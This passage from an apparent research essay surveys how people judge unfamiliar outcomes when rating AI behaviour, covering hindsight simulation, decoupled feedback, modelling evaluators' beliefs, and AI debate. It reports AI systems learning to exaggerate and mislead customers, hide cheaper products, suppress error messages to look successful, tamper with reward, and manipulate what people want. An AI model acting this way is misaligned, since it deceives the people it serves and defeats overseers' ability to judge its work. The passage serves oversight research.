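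The IDEA protocol can therefore help evaluators with the predictions involved in judging a future. They could use it to estimate how many marriages in the low-jealousy society would last twenty years, or how many people would still practice the violin after a failed audition. Hemming and colleagues note that such protocols are used only for questions of fact, so there is much less evidence that the procedure would improve a judgment about how long a widow should mourn. Researchers sometimes use it when no answer is available yet. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants scored emerging issues anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. The anonymity should reduce peer pressure there too, but nobody could check the scores at the time.

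### Scoring the parts before the whole

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed another procedure in a 2019 article on business strategy. A company deciding whether to buy a competitor would first list the main considerations, such as the quality of its managers and the likely savings. Different people would then score each item separately, using evidence about that item alone. The decision-makers would discuss the purchase as a whole only after seeing all the scores. The procedure is meant to prevent a strong first impression from biasing later judgments.

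The evidence comes mostly from hiring. In the 1950s, Kahneman had interviewers for the Israeli army score recruits on six traits, one at a time, before forming an overall impression. The scores predicted soldiers' later performance better than the earlier free-form interviews had. The overall impression did about as well, but only because the interviewers had scored the traits first. A 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews correlate 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

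An evaluator of the low-jealousy society could score its marriages, friendships, ambition, grief and violence before giving a verdict. This should keep the evaluator's reaction to one memorable widow from lowering the score for violence. But nobody can check whether grief belongs on the list or how much it should count, whereas employers who score candidates on a list of traits can correct the list after seeing how recruits perform. Scoring the parts first might also simply make evaluators more favorable, since people in Karnofsky's survey liked the separate features of a utopia more than any complete one. Researchers could have half the evaluators give a verdict before scoring the parts, and ask anyone whose verdict is much worse than their scores what the list left out.

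### AI mediators

AI systems can now run parts of a discussion. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the draft with the best predicted support, the members criticize it, and the system writes a revised version.

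More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement and how much people liked the statements. Participants got no balanced briefing, and the system didn't check whether what they wrote was true, so a group that shared a misconception could have ended up with a well-written statement of it.

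Later projects have involved more people but have mostly measured the same things. In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on one another's proposals for its future, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit summarized where they agreed. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta also held a Deliberative Poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in four countries in 2023, and several technology companies joined a forum on AI agents in 2025. Such polls can show how people's opinions of a technology change as they learn about it, but not whether they correctly predict what living with it will be like.

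*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately people predicted whether applicants would get into graduate school. The cases were so difficult that people and the AI were each right only about half the time. Participants first said how much each part of an application helped or hurt, then discussed points of disagreement with the AI, and either could revise its view. People made more accurate predictions this way than with an AI that only explained its reasoning, and they were better at judging when to rely on the AI. The method combines attribute-by-attribute scoring with discussion, so the benefit could come from either.

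AI mediators also create a risk that human ones do not. If one model mediates every group, any slant it has becomes a systematic error, as with a single AI-made survey image. Researchers would have to randomly assign different models to groups to detect the slant.

### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

Training an AI system can require many thousands of ratings, too many for overseers to study and discuss each case at length. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to address this problem by collecting many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then training a model to predict what people would say after more thought.

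More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgments. Some questions were comparisons of quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, which volunteers had to answer without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next minute and again during the three minutes after that. For the other questions, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and had up to eight minutes to search the web.

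Evans and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgments. On the quantity questions, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138, and the best method reduced it to 0.098. When they removed about 97% of the slow judgments from the training data, the same method's error rose only to 0.114. This suggests that quick judgments can replace many slow ones.

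Evans and colleagues were disappointed with their data. People's slow answers were often close to their quick ones, so there was little for a model to learn. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The best method ignored the wording of a question and relied on how other people had answered it, so it could not have made an informed prediction for a question nobody had answered. The researchers advised anyone trying again to choose tasks where extra work steadily improves the answer, collect more answers from each person, and allow richer responses than a single probability. They also suggested asking about what people value. They had started such a study, asking researchers how useful they found various papers, but too few volunteers took part.

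The web page for Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* project lists the data-collection app as discontinued. It connects the work to a larger plan in which fast AI systems learn to predict human judgments that have been improved with help. Today's language models can read a question far better than those of 2018, so the third problem is probably much smaller now. The Habermas Machine already uses a person's written opinion to predict how they will rank new statements, but it predicts what people think after a short exercise. To train a model on considered judgments, somebody would first have to collect them, and the model would also learn any mistake that most people still make after a weekend of thought.

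### Deliberation and the sources of unfamiliarity

How much deliberation can help depends on why an outcome is unfamiliar. If some evaluators have not experienced it, other participants may have. Organizers of a discussion about dialysis could include patients, and healthy participants could ask them what they did last Tuesday. This adds follow-up questions to surrogation but has the same weaknesses as surrogation alone. But nobody has the experience to answer such questions about the low-jealousy society.

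Deliberation lets participants ask an expert for reference points that a briefing left out. This can make large numbers easier to judge, although it won't enable anyone to picture ten billion people.

When an outcome would change the people who live in it, discussion can reveal that evaluators are using different standards. One may be asking whether she would be happy there as she is now, while another is asking whether people who grew up there are happy. They can agree to answer the same question, but the evidence on discussion gives no reason to expect them to learn whose standards are right. Because they all grew up in the same jealous society, their agreement would also be weak evidence that its standards are correct.

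A missing concept is the hardest thing to supply. An expert who has the concept can explain it and notice from people's questions when they have misunderstood. Without such an expert, discussion might reinforce a misunderstanding. For example, if thirteen villagers in the year 1300 spent a weekend discussing credit ratings, they could easily decide that a rating was a kind of debt to the Church, and each would become more confident because the other twelve agreed.

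## Judging before and after the consequences are known

Foresight evaluation means judging an action before its consequences occur, and hindsight evaluation means judging it after they have occurred or been simulated. Even the best-informed group is using foresight after a weekend of discussion, because the consequences haven't happened yet. Similarly, a customer who buys a television and rates the shop assistant at the till is using foresight. If the customer gives the rating after a month with the television, they are using hindsight.

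Judging in hindsight has an advantage because, for example, a customer who has used a television no longer has to predict whether it will do what they want. But some consequences, such as living in a low-jealousy society for twenty years, also change the person who judges them.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They consider a person who consults an AI system and then acts. The utility of what follows is

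U(τ; θ) = the sum of γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ) from t = k to t = k + N

- **τ** is everything that happens after the consultation, step by step.
- **k** is the moment the consultation ends, and **N** is the number of steps that count after it.
- **sₜ** is the state of the world at step t, and **aₜ** is what the person does then.
- **θ** stands for the person's preferences, which the AI system does not know at first.
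- **r** is how good a step is for someone with those preferences.
- **γ** is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less.

Nobody knows in advance exactly what will happen, so Liang and colleagues work with an average. Let z be the person's state of mind when the consultation ends. EU(s, z; θ) is then the average utility if the world starts in state s and the person acts as someone in state of mind z would. Foresight value and hindsight value both average EU over possible states of the world, but they take the probabilities from different places:

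foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s weighted by b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s weighted by P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is how likely the person thinks each state is. It depends on z, and therefore on whatever the AI system has just told them. P(s | w) is the probability that a separate world model, a system that predicts events, assigns to each state given its internal state w. If developers leave the conversation out of the world model's input, the conversation cannot affect w. It still affects hindsight value through z, because it influences what the person does next, but it no longer influences the prediction of how those actions will turn out.

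Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the product data for the only one in stock does not give its resolution. Buying it is worth 1 if it turns out to be 8K and −1 if it does not, and leaving without it is worth 0. The world model puts the chance of 8K at 20%. An honest chatbot replies that the resolution is unknown, the customer leaves, and both values are 0. An exaggerating chatbot describes the television as 8K. The customer is now 90% sure of it and buys:

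foresight value = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

hindsight value = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Training on foresight value rewards the exaggeration, because 0.8 is more than 0, while training on hindsight value rewards the honest answer, because 0 is more than −0.6. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. If its estimate of the chance had been 40%, exaggerating would have scored −0.2, still less than the honest answer's 0. A badly wrong world model will reward the wrong behavior, but the chatbot cannot increase that error by exaggerating more.

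Judging in hindsight also requires seeing consequences over a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that if a comparison between two courses of action stops after N steps, its error is at most γ to the power N + 1 of the largest possible difference between them, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps, that limit is 31%. For a society, where a step might be a year and γ might be 0.99, it is still 60% after fifty years. A simulated decade in the low-jealousy society could miss most of what matters about it, such as how children turn out when their parents have never been jealous.

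### Training on simulated hindsight

Developers can't wait fifty years for a rating, or let people buy bad televisions for the sake of the data. Liang and colleagues therefore propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. A customer consults the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy from each.
2. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
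3. A judge who knows the result chooses the shop that gave better service.
4. Developers train the chatbot towards the conversations that the judge preferred.

In their comparison, ordinary RLHF leaves out the second step. The training data came from a large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than from people. Acting as customer, world model and judge, it supplied 11,000 comparisons each for shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each product had a price and eight features, such as screen type. The chatbot could see all of these, but the customer had to ask about them.

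In the shopping setting, one small model trained with ordinary RLHF learned to please customers and mislead them. On a scale from −1 to 1, simulated customers' satisfaction averaged 0.97, while the true utility of their purchases averaged −0.71. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction was 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, which simulated results less accurately.

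A language-model judge is useful only if it judges as people would. In all ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people each, the judge preferred the same shop as the majority, and its buying decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is good evidence about shopping, though it comes from only ten scenarios.

Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant got one shopping task and a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF, and half used one trained with hindsight simulation. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

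| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row is worrying for anyone who collects ratings, because participants were about equally satisfied with both chatbots when feedback for RLHF would normally be collected, although one was giving much worse advice. Among those who used the ordinary RLHF chatbot, the first rating had no detectable relation to how well the purchase turned out.

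However, participants already knew what it is like to own a television, and the researchers had told them what to want. Hindsight supplied only one missing fact, whether the product had the feature. The study is therefore strong evidence that hindsight can correct a prediction, but it doesn't show whether hindsight improves the evaluation of something unfamiliar. An evaluator who learns how the low-jealousy society works in practice still has to decide whether it is a good one, without a product requirement to check it against.

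Even for televisions and dishwashers, the hindsight given to the judge left out the alternatives. In one conversation, a chatbot trained with hindsight simulation presented a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues explain that the judge saw nothing about the products the customer had not bought, so training did not discourage the chatbot from hiding them. A simulation of the low-jealousy society would likewise leave judges without a comparison if it left out our own society.

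### Asking again after real consequences

Researchers have also begun to collect second ratings after people have used an AI system's advice. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts users for a rating after a chatbot conversation and again when a related email arrives, such as a hotel confirmation after a conversation about a trip. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in each pair.

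Trust changed in 40 of the pairs, falling in 32 and rising in 8. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, one of whom replied that the policy was no longer in force. Another participant rated the chatbot's answer as more accurate after reading several papers on the topic of a school project.

Trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). With five measures and eight people, that could easily be luck. The second questionnaire also asked whether people would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged some to change their answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the later ratings were more accurate. People might have changed their expectations, or they might have shown hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as obvious once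 it has happened.

For some conversations, researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having an independent expert grade the chatbot's factual claims, then checking whether the first or second rating agreed better with the grades. This would have worked for the workplace policy, but not for advice on whether to leave a partner, where the two ratings may disagree because what the person wants has changed.

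A much larger study suggests that later ratings would reveal some bad advice but miss some of the worst. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that might distort a user's beliefs, take over the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than usual.

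Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "It wasn't me." A rating collected the next day would have reflected that regret. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and acted on them. Sharma and colleagues count this as harm too, but a user who still believes the theory has no reason to rate the conversation lower, even a year later.

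### When the outcome changes the judge

Someone who believes a conspiracy theory has a false belief that others could correct. The problem is harder when a person knows all the facts but has come to want different things. Paul Christiano and colleagues gave an example in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting AI systems to report what they know. An AI system could show people an advertisement that would leave them obsessed with paperclips. An evaluator who sees this future in advance will reject the advertisement, but the people living in it will be delighted with their paperclips and grateful for the advertisement. Training on those people's ratings would teach the AI system to show more advertisements like it.

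Honest reporting would not prevent this, because a truthful account of the paperclip future would say that its residents are happy and would not go back. Hindsight simulation as Liang and colleagues define it does not address the problem either, because their formulas hold θ, the person's preferences, fixed. If the consultation or its consequences change θ, a later rating measures the outcome by the new preferences, and the formulas no longer describe what the rating means. This hardly matters for a television, since few people want different things from life after buying one, but it matters for the low-jealousy society, which would change what anyone who moved there wants from life.

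What people want can change without manipulation. The paralyzed cyclist who takes up wheelchair aerobics has learned to enjoy something new, and nobody tricked them into it. But a rating looks the same whether or not the rater was manipulated. If residents of the low-jealousy society are content with a fortnight of mourning, they may have thought hard about grief and reached that view for good reasons, or the AI system that built their society may have arranged their schooling so that they would approve of it.

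Foresight evaluation avoids this problem in principle, because the future being judged cannot yet have changed the evaluators. It is easy if the future is a world turned into paperclips, which anyone can see is bad. But a realistic future might contain technologies, customs and political ideas that make no sense to an evaluator now. An evaluator who cannot tell whether the customs are good may rely on the fact that the residents seem happy. The evaluator then appears to judge in advance but is actually adopting the residents' hindsight evaluation, along with any manipulation that produced it.

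The choice of material can have the same effect. If evaluators watch recordings of ordinary days in the predicted future, they can form some opinion of their own. If they read only essays that residents have written about their lives, they have to rely mostly on the residents' opinions. An AI system that had taught everyone to write cheerful essays would then get excellent ratings whether or not their lives were good.

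People outside an outcome may not understand it well enough to judge it, and people inside it may approve only because of what somebody did to them. Simulations can have the same problem, depending on what they show. The judge in the shopping experiments learned whether a television had 8K resolution, which is a fact about the television. A simulation of the low-jealousy society could similarly show how many marriages last and how people spend their evenings. But if it showed that residents rate their lives at nine out of ten, evaluators would have to ask why residents gave that rating.

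### Decoupled feedback

One response is decoupled feedback, in which researchers ask somebody outside a future how good it would be, instead of asking the people who live in it. The idea comes from research on AI systems that can tamper with their own reward, including a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Under this rule, an AI system gains nothing by making people love their world, because their opinion of it does not count.

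Suppose an AI system could bring about any of three futures, and researchers could somehow consult people in all of them. The ratings in this example are invented and range from 0 to 10.

| Future | Rating by people in the paperclip future | Rating by people who live longer | Rating by people with more free time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone loves paperclips | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| People live longer | 0 | 8 | 7 |
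| People have more free time | 0 | 6 | 7 |

If each future's own residents rate it, the paperclip future rates highest, at 10. If only outsiders rate each future, longer lives rate highest, averaging 3.5, compared with 3 for free time and 1 for the paperclip future.

If the third future is removed, the paperclip future wins again. The people who live longer rate it 1, while the paperclip enthusiasts, who despise everything else, rate longer lives 0. Asking outsiders therefore helps only if most of them have not been manipulated. Even if an AI system could not gain by making people love their own future, it might still gain by making them hate the alternatives.

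Foresight evaluation is the simplest kind of decoupled feedback because today's evaluators are the obvious outsiders to ask. People in other possible futures would know more than we do, but a strange world would be unfamiliar to them too. Christiano and colleagues suggest leaving the judgment to people in the near future, which is a form of deferral. In each version, someone still has to understand an outcome they have not experienced, and decoupling protects their judgment from only one source of error.

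Another approach uses hindsight for predictions and foresight for evaluations. Developers would train a model to predict events by comparing its predictions with what actually happened. When an AI system proposed an action, the model would predict the consequences, and an evaluator would judge them before anyone carried out the action. The people who live with the consequences would never supply the ratings used to train the system.

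The first half of this, predicting what will happen, already works for ordinary events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about matters such as politics and company decisions. For each question, the model was given only news from before a cutoff date and was rewarded for giving a high probability to what then happened. On 293 new questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score (lower is better) improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

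A predictor like this could make simulated consequences more trustworthy, since anyone can check its record. But its questions resolved within days or weeks, and many similar events had happened before. It has no past low-jealousy societies to learn from. A Brier score also measures only how accurately a model predicts what happens, so a model could forecast an election perfectly without containing any information about whether the right candidate won.

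### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Researchers could allow for an evaluator's mistaken predictions when interpreting the answer, rather than trying to improve those predictions. For example, an evaluator might call the low-jealousy society "worse" because they think its government drugs people. Researchers who know this can treat the answer as a judgment about a society whose government drugs people.

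Work on this idea began with a simpler problem, partial observability, in which evaluators see only part of what an AI system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while a person watches a log of its commands. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the person takes a clean log as a good sign, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

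Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. If RLHF then produces behavior that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, that behavior must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system looks good by making the evaluator overestimate the results more than the best behavior would. In overjustification, the system accepts worse results so that the evaluator will not underestimate it. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

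Every written description leaves an outcome only partly observable, since two paragraphs omit nearly everything about a society. Liang and colleagues point out that misprediction is a separate problem. A customer could see every feature of a television today and still be wrong about how it will suit them next year.

If researchers know what the evaluator believed on seeing each log, they can account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behavior in any of them. Training that accounted for the simulated evaluator's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the failed case and the lucky one, the ratings fitted more than one account of what the evaluator wanted, even though the evaluator's beliefs were known exactly.

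Real evaluators do not hold beliefs about every command in a log. They think in broader terms, such as whether the installation worked. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe outcomes by their features:

true value = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

rating = ε₁R₁ + ε₂R₂ + …

For each feature, λ is how much of it the outcome really has, ε is how much of it the evaluator believes the outcome has, and R is how much the evaluator likes or dislikes that feature. The evaluator's rating depends on ε when it should depend on λ. Lang and Forré assume that researchers know λ, ε and the ratings, and need to work out R.

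One of their examples is about computer code. In a simplified version with invented ratings, only two features matter: whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. An evaluator gives program A a rating of 5, believing that it works and is safe. In fact, it has a flaw that the evaluator missed. The rating shows that a working program is worth 5 to this person:

R(works) = 5

It does not show how much they mind security flaws, because they did not think they were looking at one. Every value of R(flaw) fits the data, including a positive one, so an AI system trained on this feedback might learn to add flaws. Lang and Forré call what the ratings leave open the ambiguity. Now the evaluator rates program B, which also works, and this time they notice the flaw. They give it −3:

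R(works) + R(flaw) = −3, so R(flaw) = −8

true value of A = 5 − 8 = −3

Researchers now know that A is a bad program by the evaluator's own standards, although the evaluator still thinks it is a good one.

The ambiguity consists of all changes to R that would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of some outcome. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough for researchers to produce the real features of every possible outcome by scaling, adding and subtracting the sets of features the evaluator believed they saw. Evaluators can be wrong about many outcomes as long as they sometimes recognize each thing that matters.

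Background knowledge can also reduce the number of judgments needed. In another of their examples, a child rates stories that vary in four features, and researchers need four suitable stories to work out what she likes. If they already know that a child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of her liking for moral lessons, three are enough.

The result separates errors that this method could correct from errors it could not. Healthy people who expect misery on dialysis because of impact bias are rating a miserable life. If researchers know this and also have ratings of lives that the same people expect to be pleasant, they might estimate what these people would think of dialysis as patients experience it. The method could not correct for a missing concept. If the low-jealousy society has a bond that takes the place of sexual exclusiveness, and no evaluator recognizes it in any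 description, then ε is zero for that feature in every rating, and collecting more ratings would not reveal whether evaluators would value it.

Researchers also do not have a list of the features an evaluator considers. Lang and Forré show that they do not need an exact list if the researchers' model covers the evaluator's. A model does this if, whatever values the evaluator might place on their own features, some setting of the model gives the same true values and the same ratings. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, fitting it to the ratings recovers the evaluator's real values.

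A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it can leave more ambiguity. In one example, the evaluator watches a hand press a button on a small grid. They see the grid from below, so some scenes look the same as their mirror images. A model that lets mirror-image scenes have different values covers the evaluator's, but no rating could show which of the two the evaluator prefers. Requiring both to have the same value removes the ambiguity, and it is safe here because the evaluator does not care which way round the scene is.

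Lang and Forré suggest using a large language model's internal activity as the list of features. One copy of the model would read the full facts. Another would see only what the evaluator saw and would imitate the evaluator's understanding, including its gaps. To produce this imitation, developers might prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator or use an earlier, less capable version. They would find the weights that best predict the human ratings from the second copy's activity, then apply the same weights to the first copy's activity.

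They did not test the proposal, and they call the imitation its most speculative part. A model can give the answer a mistaken person would give while its internal activity reflects the truth. If so, the second copy's internal activity would reflect the security flaw the evaluator missed. Developers would then treat the evaluator's rating of 5 as approval of the flaw, the error they were trying to avoid. Small errors may be tolerable. For the earlier version of the theory, Lang and colleagues prove that slightly wrong assumptions about a person's beliefs lead to only slightly wrong conclusions about their values, provided there is no ambiguity.

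All of this assumes that the evaluator already has R. Some participants in the kidney experiments changed their choices even though the facts on the screen stayed the same, so modeling their beliefs perfectly would not have revealed any errors to correct.

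## Judging with AI assistance

Developers can help evaluators while they are still thinking, instead of correcting their answers afterward. For example, if an evaluator is about to reject the low-jealousy society because she assumes its government drugs people, an AI assistant could point out that the description does not mention drugs.

Most methods of this kind replace a question the evaluator cannot answer with smaller ones they can. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions from the UK AI Security Institute, presents this as the idea behind scalable oversight.

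### Critique, debate and decomposition

In critique, an AI system lists the flaws it finds in a piece of work, and the evaluator checks them. Someone who cannot tell whether a long plan is good may still be able to tell whether a particular objection to it is correct. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may defer to an assistant that gives a persuasive explanation, in which case having a person involved adds little.

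Supporters of debate between AI systems expect honest debaters to have an advantage because it should be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Debaters who disagree about a long argument can also narrow the dispute to one step, so the human judge has to assess only that step.

Decomposition openly divides a judgment into smaller checks. Each year, US courts review millions of default judgments, which are rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes an assistant that checks each case against a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the documents it relied on. For requirements that took a lot of searching, the assistant reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. This task suits decomposition unusually well because the law already specifies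 what to check.

Nobody has a list like that for the low-jealousy society, but an evaluator could start with questions like these:

| Smaller question | What an assistant could provide | What the evaluator must still judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the government drug people? | A reminder that the text does not mention it | Nothing, if they accept the text |
| Would marriages last longer? | Figures on couples who feel little jealousy today | Whether those couples are a good guide to a whole society |
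| Does the widow still miss her husband after two weeks? | A guess, since the text does not specify | Whether to rely on the guess |
| Is two weeks long enough to mourn? | Arguments on both sides | The answer |
| How much should shorter grief count against longer marriages? | A check that the evaluator's answers are consistent | How much each matters |

Debate could make the question about mourning more precise. Suppose one debater argues that a woman who sleeps normally two weeks after her husband's death cannot have loved him much. The other replies that some people today recover quickly after losing someone they plainly loved. The first debater must then say whether long grief matters only as evidence of love or is valuable in itself. If it matters only as evidence, the debaters disagree about whether quick recovery shows weaker love, which is a factual question. Otherwise, the evaluator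 has to decide whether something would be missing from the life of a widow who loved her husband just as much but recovered in two weeks.

That is easier than judging a whole society, because the evaluator has to think about only one woman. But more facts about her might not settle the question. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue similarly that when a problem in AI safety research is broken into smaller questions, some of them will still require judgment, and experts will disagree about them. Decomposition helps as long as people judge each part better than they judge the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often they do.

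Decomposition also cannot supply a question that nobody thinks to ask. If people in the low-jealousy society have a kind of bond we have no concept of, that bond will not appear in the table.

### Testing debate on people

Early experiments were encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong, and found that people judged more accurately after a debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that judges of debates were up to 88% accurate on questions about a text. In both debate studies, the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, so they had useful facts to pass on.

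People judging a controversial outcome may know some of the facts and resist the rest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave an answer, spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and answered again. The debaters and consultants were all copies of GPT-4o, and the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time.

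Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and quantum computers, which makes the task closer to judging an unfamiliar outcome. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

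| Topic and method | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Unfamiliar technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Unfamiliar technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate looks larger for unfamiliar technology, but the debate judges started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and ten points below the consultancy group. Part of their improvement may therefore be a return toward 50%. After the debate, they were still wrong more than four times in ten.

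Debate seems to help partly by protecting people from bad advice. In 140 of the COVID-19 sessions, a judge who had started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and about half of these judges changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Skeptics also improved after debate, but their final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

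Debate also improved how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, though not enough to make that confidence trustworthy. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25, so people who had talked to a consultant would have done better by always saying 50%.

High confidence was more informative in Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar technology. Of all the people who judged a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When several people's votes were combined, with more weight given to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other people afterward did not improve accuracy further.

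### Confirmation bias

An oversight method can easily do better than trusting a consultant that is wrong half the time. But people using a real AI system usually know that it is right most of the time, so the method should do better than just believing the system. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspected that some earlier successes involved little oversight.

Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations from Bowman's 2022 experiment. On a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

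An invented example shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer:

person alone = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.48

model alone = 0.7

person and model = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79

A person and a model judging together do better than either alone, but the person has not caught any mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer. The person stops improving the judgments once the model has all of the person's knowledge.

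The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, since they may have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear in the other half of Bowman's experiment, which asked about stories too long to read in the time allowed. Participants there could not have known the answers already, so they must have gained something else from talking to the model.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from an early ChatGPT model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

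In the second, 106 people worked through 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial probability, saw an answer from GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written for that answer. The list did not help. The group that received it got 73% correct, compared with 74% for the group without it.

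After their research, people in both groups became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took their failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Stating an opinion before seeing the model's answer did not prevent this.

Experts thought that only 39% of the checks GPT-4 suggested were likely to help a nonexpert find its mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model could probably write better checks. But it would also be right more often, so people would have more reason to trust it, even when it was wrong.

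An evaluator who reads an AI system's verdict on the low-jealousy society may be even more vulnerable. Someone who checks a legal answer for long enough might find a statute that contradicts it, but no document can contradict the claim that two weeks of mourning is enough. An evaluator who looks for evidence against that claim may find none and wrongly become more confident in it.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

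If AI systems are better than people at most of a task, developers could ask people to judge only the part that people still do better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and decided whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran the rater up to 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

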